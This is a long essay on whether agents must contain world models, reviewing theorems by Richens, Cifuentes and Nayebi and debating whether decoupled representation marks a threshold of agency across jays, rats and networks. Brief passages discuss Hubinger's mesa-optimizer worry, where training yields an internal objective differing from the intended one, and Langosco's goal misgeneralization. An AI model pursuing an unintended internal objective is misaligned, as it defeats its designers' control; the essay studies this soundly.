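A second theorem in the same paper covers agents that pursue only one-step goals, which require the next state to belong to some set. Such an agent has to identify the action most likely to succeed, but it doesn't have to estimate the probability of success.

Suppose pushing the door and kicking it work equally often. Either action is then optimal, whether both work 10% of the time or 90%, so the agent's choice doesn't reveal how often they work. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect performance on all one-step goals doesn't narrow the possible values of any transition probability. The goals with 20 pushes avoid this problem because the agent has to choose between two predictions about the same action.

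### A model in the policy and a model in use

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem shows that a policy encodes a transition model, not that the agent plans with it. Their paper also appeared in conference proceedings as *General agents need world models*. Both titles can mislead, because "contain" suggests that the model is a separate component and "need" suggests that the agent uses it.

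A lookup table shows how little the theorem requires. For the door, it would list "right" for every *k* up to 6 and "left" from 7 onwards. The number 0.35 is implicit in where the entries change, but no entry contains it. Somebody may have used a transition model to write the table, or long training may have produced it, but an agent that reads its first move from the table doesn't consult a model or search.

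The agent doesn't need a plan for the rest of the task either. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, points out that after the first step, an agent can do as well as possible on these goals by moving at random. The goals have no deadline, so this eventually brings the agent back to the door for all 20 pushes. A goal of depth 41 therefore requires one decision about probabilities followed by many repetitions, not a 41-step plan. Cifuentes adds that the result might not hold if the agent also had to be quick.

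The proof uses about 20 such questions for each transition. With 20 states and 5 actions there are 2,000 possible transitions, so a table of about 40,000 first moves would be enough to answer them all. A table for every possible goal would be far larger, because the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. A real agent with broad abilities would therefore plausibly store something more compact and calculate from it. But that argument depends on memory limits, which the theorem does not assume.

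An agent can also consult a transition model without searching. It could store a separate estimate of the transition probability, 0.35, and at the moment of choice multiply it by 20 and press left if *k* is at least 7. It would never work through a sequence of actions. Recovering the probability from its choices wouldn't distinguish it from the agent with the table, or from one that imagined thousands of series of pushes and counted the results.

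Test 2 in the two-room example could distinguish some of these agents because it changes which room leads to which reward. A planner could correct one stored transition and recalculate, whereas an agent with a table of first moves would have to learn new entries. The 2025 theorem assumes that transitions never change, so an agent could meet its conditions and still fail Test 2. The 2024 theorem is closer to Test 2 because it concerns adaptation to change, but it too covers only what an agent must have learned, not how the agent uses it.

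The theorem also doesn't cover the networks in which researchers have found the best evidence of planning. The Sokoban network pursues one kind of goal, and nobody can give it a goal such as pushing a box into a certain square at most seven times. Researchers learned how it builds a path by examining its weights and activations, which they couldn't have done from its policy alone. The networks that gave nearly perfect directions around Manhattan without a coherent map aren't counterexamples, because they made accurate predictions on familiar trips, while the theorem requires success across a wide range of goals.

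Richens and colleagues see an advantage in working from the policy, because their procedure needs no access to activations and no probe that might be doing part of the computation. They also argue that editing a network's internal states to test for a world model risks circular reasoning, because expecting consistent behaviour after an edit already assumes that the network has a causal model. This objection seems too strong for Othello-GPT. Li and colleagues measured whether the network chose moves that fit the edited board, rather than assuming it would, and it could have failed to do so.

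### Random choices, hidden states and average success

The original theorem assumes that the agent never chooses at random. Cifuentes removes this assumption for agents with δ below 0.5. An agent that tossed a coin between the two buttons would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, so at δ = 0.5 the experimenter might learn nothing from the agent's choices. Below that limit, the experimenter can look for the point where the agent's more frequent choice changes. For the door, with δ = 0.2, the error bound rises from 0.12 to 0.23.

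Cifuentes also proves the result for agents that can't fully observe their surroundings. It applies even to an agent for which every state looks the same, provided that the agent still succeeds as often as the definition requires. Such an agent may achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has, because the goals refer to the real states. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, a perfect agent wouldn't have to know the underlying transitions. The result therefore depends on the choice of goals, and it is odd to require an animal or a robot to achieve goals about states it can never detect.

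In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) replaces the requirement that agents succeed on every goal with one that they perform well on average. This is more realistic, since the agents Richens and colleagues tested each failed some goals completely. When states are fully observed, good average performance on the goals used for extraction is still enough to extract a transition model with low average error.

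Nayebi proves that an agent needs memory when the environment has hidden states. Suppose an agent has to bet on whether an event will follow a certain series of actions. The event has a probability of 90% after one history and 10% after another, but the agent's latest observation is the same in both cases. If its memory is also in the same state, it has to bet the same way both times, so it will win half its bets on average when it could have won 90%. An agent that does better must have a memory that distinguishes the two histories. This generalizes the argument that Clayton and Dickinson's jays must have kept some record of their caches. Like that argument, it leaves open what form the record takes.

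Nayebi also shows that a simple bet may not reveal what probability an agent has encoded for an event, since the agent should bet on the event whether that probability is 60% or 90%. An experimenter can find the probability by offering the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds, then varying the odds until the agent switches. As with the door, the experimenter learns a probability without learning how the agent arrived at its choice.

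## Whether decoupled representation marks a threshold of agency

Under the theorems, anything counts as an agent if its choices achieve its goals often enough. Philosophers usually require more. A thermostat and a host can both turn up the heating in a cold room, but the host does it because she thinks the room is cold and wants her guests to be comfortable. Decoupled representation might be what separates the host from the thermostat, which would make it a threshold of agency. Or it might be one of several useful capacities that agents have to different degrees.

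### The case for a threshold

Sterelny developed the idea of decoupled representation to explain human agency. As Spurrett describes it, he was trying to connect how human minds are built with how people explain one another's behaviour. For example, people might say that Anna took an umbrella because she believed it would rain and wanted to stay dry. This can be literally true only if Anna has an inner state about rain that is separate from her taking the umbrella. In a detection system, the same state registers the cue and triggers the response, so nothing in it corresponds to a belief. Decoupled representations provide the separate state that a belief requires. Sterelny concludes that everyday talk about beliefs is roughly right about humans, and plausibly about some other primates.

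Brinck and Gärdenfors sort intentional agents into levels, where an intentional agent is one whose behaviour makes sense in terms of beliefs and desires. An animal reaches the lowest level once it adds information to what its senses deliver. A bird that swallows an object because it takes it for food can be wrong about the object, unlike an animal responding purely by reflex. At the next level the animal has an *inner world*, a coherent system of detached representations in which it can try out actions before performing one. At the highest level it also has a detached representation of itself, which it needs to plan for desires it doesn't have yet.

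On their account, an inner world alone doesn't enable anyone to act. To keep a dental appointment, a patient who knows that Liz Taylor is due at noon on 1 April must also know that she is Liz Taylor and that today is 1 April. Likewise, a rat can't use a map of a maze unless it represents its current position on the map.

In 2008, the cognitive scientist Giovanni Pezzulo argued that a true mind, as opposed to a system that merely adapts, begins when an organism can generate its own representation of something that isn't yet the case and use it to choose what to do.

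The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a similar point with a series of imaginary creatures. *Darwinian* creatures are born with fixed behaviour, and those with the wrong behaviour die. *Skinnerian* creatures try different actions and repeat those that bring rewards, but the first mistake may kill them. *Popperian* creatures first test actions on an inner model, so a bad idea can fail without harming them. (The philosopher Karl Popper had remarked that this lets our hypotheses die in our place.) *Gregorian* creatures also use thinking tools from their culture, including words. Dennett thought that many animals, even some invertebrates, are Popperian to some extent. For him, a system has beliefs if treating it as a believer reliably predicts its behaviour, whether or not it tests actions on an inner model. Brinck and Gärdenfors reject this view because they want a criterion based on a property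 of the system itself.

*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) proposes that the essential property of an agent, natural or artificial, is the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of its actions. This comes close to defining agency as Popperian testing.

These proposals agree that an important change occurs when behaviour stops depending directly on the stimulus, but they place the threshold differently. Sterelny requires information that isn't tied to one response, while Pezzulo requires a representation of something that isn't the case. A jay's memory of its caches meets Sterelny's condition but may not meet Pezzulo's. The 2026 proposal is stricter than either, because an animal could remember distant food and use that memory for many purposes without modelling the consequences of its own actions.

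### Where the line would fall

Christensen objects that decoupling is found throughout the multicellular animals and that Sterelny's definition of it doesn't capture belief-like representation. If he is right, crossing Sterelny's threshold does little to explain what makes human agency special.

Papineau uses an example to show how a definition based on response breadth could be too broad. The vervet monkey has several responses to a martial eagle, but it might have separate states for a close eagle, a distant one and one in between, each tied to a single response. It would then have three detection systems with fine-grained cues. Sterelny replies that the monkey's representation of an eagle as such is still not tied to any one response. Papineau accepts this but prefers to define a representation as decoupled if it leads to different behaviour in combination with different motivational states.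 For example, the same bell might prompt a rat to press a lever when hungry and pull a chain when thirsty.

His definition excludes some animals that behave in varied ways. A frog catches flies, steers around obstacles and jumps away from looming threats, but it uses different visual information for each, and damage to its visual system can remove one ability while sparing the others. The definition also excludes behaviour learned only as a link between stimulus and response. An animal trained this way to press a lever when a bell rings will do so whether or not it is hungry. If it has also learned which outcome the response produces, it presses only when it wants that outcome.

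Papineau expects decoupling in his sense to be more common than Sterelny does. Sterelny conjectures that it may have arrived only when great apes began to track one another's minds, but Papineau points out that Sterelny's own explanation of some rat experiments commits him to attributing it to rats too. So the threshold might lie among the apes, somewhere before the rats, or near the origin of nervous systems, depending on whose reading of "decoupled" is correct.

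In a thesis defending Sterelny, Walmsley (2022) argues that neither Christensen's objection nor one by Akins and Pollon requires a major revision of the theory. Akins and Pollon argue that detection systems can't explain a great deal of even the most basic behaviour. But Walmsley concedes that Sterelny gives few details of how simple control gradually becomes complex control. He also accepts that behaviour often consists of ongoing coordination, in which input and output are less clearly separated than Sterelny suggests, and he adds both points to the account.

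That seems a reasonable defence of the theory, but it weakens the case for a sharp threshold. If animals got from detection to decoupling by small steps, decoupling could be very important even if no animal was the first to have it. Christensen was still looking for a dividing line. In *Model-based representation as the basis for the emergence of representationally mediated flexibility* (2008), he observed that researchers disagree about which kind of representation marks the emergence of cognition; his own candidate, as the title indicates, was model-based representation.

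### Beliefs without preferences

A theory of agency needs an account of motivation as well as information, because information doesn't produce behaviour by itself. An animal that knows where the water is will go there only if it wants water more than anything else it could get.

Sterelny thinks the argument for decoupled beliefs doesn't carry over to desires. Decoupling helps when the environment is confusing, especially when other organisms make it so, but the parts of one body gain nothing by deceiving each other. An animal can therefore rely on *drives*, such as thirst, which signal that something in the body has moved away from its normal level. When drives conflict, a built-in ranking can decide between them. *Preferences* represent a desired state of the outside world and allow an animal to reason about how to bring it about. Sterelny believes that they occur in few species and don't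 control all behaviour even in humans. According to Spurrett, Sterelny finds the cases of belief and preference that are hardest to dispute in calculating games like bridge and chess.

Spurrett first objects that an honest signal can still be ambiguous. Artificial sweeteners activate receptors whose function is to detect digestible sugars. The sense of temperature combines several kinds of receptor, which are unevenly spread over the skin. The human nose has about eight cold receptors for every warm one, while the cheeks and chin have about four. An animal may therefore need to track its own needs robustly, as a reed warbler tracks cuckoo eggs.

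Even a perfect signal wouldn't determine what an animal should do. A cold animal can shiver, huddle with others or move somewhere warmer, and these options differ in how much energy they use and how dangerous they are. A fixed ranking of drives may put warmth first without helping the animal choose between huddling and moving. Spurrett thinks this favours a general sensitivity to reward, which natural selection can set up and experience can adjust.

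Spurrett also thinks that Sterelny has chosen the wrong thing to explain. At its core, the everyday idea of desire is that people want some things more than others and act on the stronger want. This requires values that can be compared, but not reasoning about means and ends. On his view, such reasoning lets an agent simulate the results of possible actions, which it then judges by the same values that guide its ordinary behaviour.

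Papineau doubts that there is a sharp difference between drives and preferences. Sterelny counts the ability to learn new wants as an advantage of preferences, but many birds and mammals have this ability. An animal that regularly passes a landmark on the way to food comes to value the landmark, and reaching it can then reward new behaviour even when no food follows. Sterelny also holds that preferences free motivation from immediate feeling. Papineau responds with the case of Elliott, a patient described by the neurologist Antonio Damasio. Elliott no longer reacted emotionally to the options he considered, and he could reflect on an everyday choice for up to half an hour without deciding.

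Elliott's case suggests that belief-like states aren't enough for agency. He could still think about his options, so he seems to have lacked a way for those thoughts to motivate him. But an agent doesn't need preferences in Sterelny's demanding sense either. Values it can compare are enough, and a hungry rat has those. On Papineau's definition of decoupling, the question hardly arises, because a state that can serve only one motive isn't decoupled.

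### Agency without an inner world

Some philosophers think agency requires much less than decoupled representation. In 2009, Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed that an agent is a system that distinguishes itself from its surroundings, is the source of some of its interactions with them, and can succeed or fail by a standard of its own. A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets these conditions. It senses whether the concentration is rising or falling and changes direction less often when it is rising, which requires no map or picture of the sugar ahead. It can succeed or fail by its own standard because it needs the sugar to survive.

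Learning doesn't by itself require an internal model of the world. The box jellyfish *Tripedalia cystophora* has no central brain, but it can learn from collisions to respond differently to a visual pattern. A change in how strongly it responds could be enough to explain this.

A defender of the threshold can accept all this and reply that bacteria have a simpler kind of agency than the kind Sterelny set out to explain. The dispute is then partly about the word "agent" and partly about where an explanation of agency should start. If a jay's behaviour is only an elaborate version of what a bacterium does, the explanation should start with the simpler behaviour rather than with inner models.

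A more radical challenge concerns tasks that seem to require representation. In 1994, the philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio called a task *representation-hungry* if it concerns something absent, or something that gives no single reliable signal. In one of their examples, a macaque avoids fighting a monkey it has seen grooming a high-ranking female, since she may come to that monkey's aid. The grooming is over before any fight would start, so the macaque seems to need an inner record of it. Clark and Toribio argued that opponents of inner representations had yet to explain such cases.

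Facchin, in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, replies that this wrongly assumes that the environment usually lacks the information an agent needs to deal with an absent target. A tourist who lands near Milan can find the cathedral without any inner map by following signs and asking people. Some wasps use chemicals to mark places they have visited, so they don't have to remember them. Robots with no memory have learned to solve branching mazes by using their position relative to the walls to store the information they need. In the macaques' case, allies tend to stay close together and dominant animals display their rank, so a monkey may be able to see whom to avoid.

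Facchin claims only that the challenge fails, not that animals have no representations. His argument works well for *Portia*, which he also discusses, because the spider may follow the connections with its eyes while the whole layout is in view. It works less well for jays, because nothing in the tray showed them whether the buried worms would still be fresh. One clear case is enough to show that an animal can carry such information inside it, even if, as Facchin holds, cases in which an animal gets no help from its surroundings are exceptional.

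The tourist also supplies her own goal, even if the environment stores much of the map. The signs point to platforms, exits and toilets as well as to the metro, and which ones she follows depends on her wanting to see the cathedral. Facchin considers the objection that she has to select the right signs, but answers that he isn't trying to explain how she does it. That selection, though, is most of what a theory of agency has to explain.

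### Tests for agency

The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine proposed a criterion for goal-directed action that experimenters can apply directly. Whether the animal acts must depend on how much it values the outcome and on whether the action causes that outcome.

To test the first condition, experimenters train a rat to press a lever for food. Then they take the rat away from the lever and make the food unattractive, for example by feeding the rat until it is full. They return it to the lever but deliver no food, so the rat can't learn anything new by pressing. A rat that now presses less must be using what it knows about the outcome. After long training, rats often keep pressing, which is the usual sign of a habit.

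Experimenters test the second condition by giving the food just as often when the rat doesn't press. Rats then stop pressing. But in a version Papineau describes, a brief flash comes before each extra delivery, and the rats do press. They behave as if the flash explains the extra food and the lever explains the rest.

Meeting this criterion doesn't require decoupled knowledge of causes. Sterelny objects that the rats have used what they know about the lever in only one way, by pressing it. Papineau agrees, and suggests that this knowledge may be only a tendency to press the lever when hungry. He thinks most animals store their general knowledge of causes in this form, so they can't use it for other actions.

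The criterion does not require planning either. *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, an online post about AI safety, discusses the idea that model-based reinforcement learning produces goal-directed behaviour and model-free learning produces habits. The match is only approximate. The test of the outcome's value has the same logic as Test 1 in the two-room example, and a successor representation passes that test without a full transition model.

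Some philosophers instead judge whether an artificial system is an agent by how it was trained. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, while those trained by supervised learning, in which each output is compared with a correct answer, are not. Both learn to produce different outputs for different inputs, which is enough for agency on the philosopher Fred Dretske's criteria. But only reinforcement learning is sensitive to an output's instrumental value, meaning what the output leads to later. In later work, Butlin distinguishes this minimal agency from a richer kind. He argues that a system that searches forward with a model of its environment can do something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons.

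Evan Hubinger and colleagues used a different property to define an *optimiser* in 2019. They called a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap does not meet their definition, since it is very good at keeping water in a bottle only because people designed it well. Hubinger and colleagues worried that training might produce an optimiser whose internal objective differs from the one its designers intended.

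Internal search doesn't separate tools from agents. A navigation app is an optimiser because it searches through possible routes for the fastest, but it hands the result to a driver and stops. The bacterium doesn't search in this sense, yet it keeps acting on its own behalf. Search does affect how a system copes with obstacles. A system without it may repeat a familiar action that no longer works, while an optimiser can find a new way to reach its objective. This makes an optimiser more useful if its objective is right and more dangerous if it isn't, but only if its output leads to action.

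### Five cases

The table compares two animals and three networks on these criteria. The second column shows whether the system has a decoupled representation, and the third whether it has a detached one. The fourth shows whether it meets Dickinson and Balleine's two conditions. The fifth shows whether it learns from the later effects of its own outputs, and the last whether it searches for plans that score well on an inner objective.

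| System | Decoupled | Detached | Goal-directed | Learns from effects | Internal search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caching jay | Yes | Disputed | Value yes, causal link disputed | Yes | Not shown |
| Rat at a choice point | Yes | Yes | Yes, except for habits | Yes | Disputed |
| Othello-GPT | Disputed | No | No | No | No |
| Chess network | Disputed | Partly | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
| Sokoban network | Disputed | Partly | Disputed | Yes | Disputed |

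The sight of the tray could prompt the jay's memory, so the memory may not be detached. Jays respond to a change in an outcome's value, since they searched less for crickets after learning that crickets decay. It is less clear that they are sensitive to the link between hiding food and finding it later. They abandon a tray that loses its worms, but the model of Brea and colleagues explains this without assuming that they have any expectation about the tray. Experimenters could test this sensitivity directly by filling a tray with food whether or not the jay had hidden any there, and seeing whether the jay stopped hiding food in it.

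Researchers disagree about whether the rat is searching. Sweeps down both paths look like the rat is generating options, but nobody has shown that it scores the two paths and chooses the better one.

In all three networks, a represented fact can contribute to many different outputs, which is a kind of response breadth. But none of the networks has decoupled representations on Papineau's definition, because none has a second motive that could lead it to use the same information differently. The chess network comes closest, since it often played a different move from the same position when researchers shifted its activations so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The shift was a little like a change of mood, but the researchers imposed it, and there is no evidence that the network makes such changes by itself.

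The plans of the chess and Sokoban networks are only partly detached, because the board that prompts them is always in the input.

Whether the chess network learned from the effects of its outputs depends on how much of its training one includes. The network learned to imitate the results of searches by an earlier version of the program. This is supervised learning, since each position came with a target. But the program produced those targets by playing against itself, and what won games shaped the later targets. The network isn't an agent by Butlin's criterion if one considers only its own weight updates, but the whole cycle of play, search and training looks much more like reinforcement learning. This is awkward for a criterion based on training, because two identical networks could differ in agency if one had learned by copying the other's answers.

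The evidence shows that the chess network looks ahead along particular lines of play, but not that it searches internally by generating lines and choosing among them by score. The complete chess program is clearly an optimiser, because it runs such a search outside the network.

The Sokoban network generates competing routes, but a strict reading of Hubinger's definition of a mesa-optimizer also requires the network to score them by an internal objective, and nobody has found a score for a whole plan. Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer, which is correct only under a looser definition that counts competition between routes as scoring them.

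### Whether a training reward gives a network goals

The remaining disputed entries concern goal-directed action in the chess and Sokoban networks. Experimenters can't test whether either network, as it stands, would act differently if an outcome lost its value. They can feed a rat until it no longer wants food, but neither network has an input that would make a checkmate or a filled target worth less. Training a network further with a new reward would change its weights, so it wouldn't test the original network. The Sokoban network responds when a wall makes a push useless, but what it has learned about the effects of a push is fixed in its weights.

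The reward used in training explains why the Sokoban network has the tendencies it has, but not whether those tendencies include a goal. The reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to adjust the weights. When training ends, the weights stay fixed and the network plays without any reward, so we can't assume that its goal is whatever its training rewarded.

*Human Goals Are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) expresses in its title a common doubt about machine agency, that a machine's goals are borrowed from the people who built or use it. The Sokoban network fits this description, since researchers chose the game and the reward. But the outside origin of its goals can't be the whole reason to deny that they are its own, because a jay's appetites are its own even though they came from natural selection.

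Two other differences seem more important. A jay that fails to find food may starve, so success matters to the jay itself, in the sense that Barandiaran and his colleagues require. Nothing comparable happens to a network that leaves a box in the wrong place. The jay also has several wants, whose strength changes with what it has just eaten. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, an online post, uses the word "desires" rather than "goals" for motives that can conflict, as when someone wants both to get up early and to stay in bed. The Sokoban network's training combined all rewards into one number, and there is no sign that the network has conflicting desires.

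A network can also pursue something other than what its training rewarded. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a network on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the network often ran past it to the end. It had been rewarded for getting the coin, so we can't tell from the reward alone what it had learned to seek. It may have acquired a goal of reaching the end of the level, or only a habit of running in one direction.

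The Sokoban network would allow a better test of that difference. Researchers could train it on levels in which every target lies in one corner room, then move the targets elsewhere. If the network still pushed boxes into the old room by routes it had never used, and found another way when its first route was blocked, filling that room could reasonably be called the network's own goal. If it only repeated familiar pushes, the behavior would be better described as a habit. The present evidence supports attributing a modest goal to the network, that of joining boxes to targets, because it finds new routes for doing so. The evidence gives no reason to attribute any wider goal, such as winning or getting rewards.

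### One threshold or a profile

Several philosophers reject a single threshold for agency. Leonard Dung describes an artificial system's agency by a profile with five dimensions: how goal-directed it is, how autonomous it is, how directly it can affect the world, how far ahead it can plan, and whether it acts for reasons. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper, also recommends treating agency as having several dimensions, each of which may be more or less developed. An abstract quoted in *refinement of active inference agency ontology* uses three distinct categories instead. It separates reactive from sentient behaviour and adds intentional behaviour, in which a preferred endpoint drives the agent.

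A single threshold has one advantage over these schemes. If a property is essential to agents in the way that *Agency as a functional kind* proposes, we should be able to infer a good deal about what else a system can do from finding that property in it, which a list of five scores doesn't let us do.

The five cases are evidence against treating decoupled representation as a threshold of agency. Jays have decoupled memories but haven't been shown to plan, while the Sokoban network plans using representations that serve only one goal. If these capacities always appeared in the same order, a threshold between any two of them would separate more developed agents from less developed ones, but neither of these systems is simply further along than the other.

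The capacities are still linked. Offline planning needs states that can represent an action without immediately causing it, so it requires representation that is at least partly decoupled from response. Comparing plans that serve different needs requires the same information to be available to different motives. These links explain why the capacities often occur together in animals, which have to feed, hide and find mates with one body. Training can produce one capacity without the others because it can reward a network for a single task.

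For now, a profile seems to describe agency better than a threshold does, though it can still give a yes-or-no answer for a particular purpose. Internal search, along with the criterion that guides it, is the relevant feature for judging whether a system will find new means to an unintended end. If the question is whether a fact learned for one purpose will be available for another, the relevant feature is decoupling, the change Sterelny's account describes best.

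A profile can also vary within one individual. A rat that has pressed the same lever for months may keep pressing it for food it no longer wants, and on the same day take a new route to water because it is thirsty. The rat meets Dickinson and Balleine's criterion only when it takes the new route.
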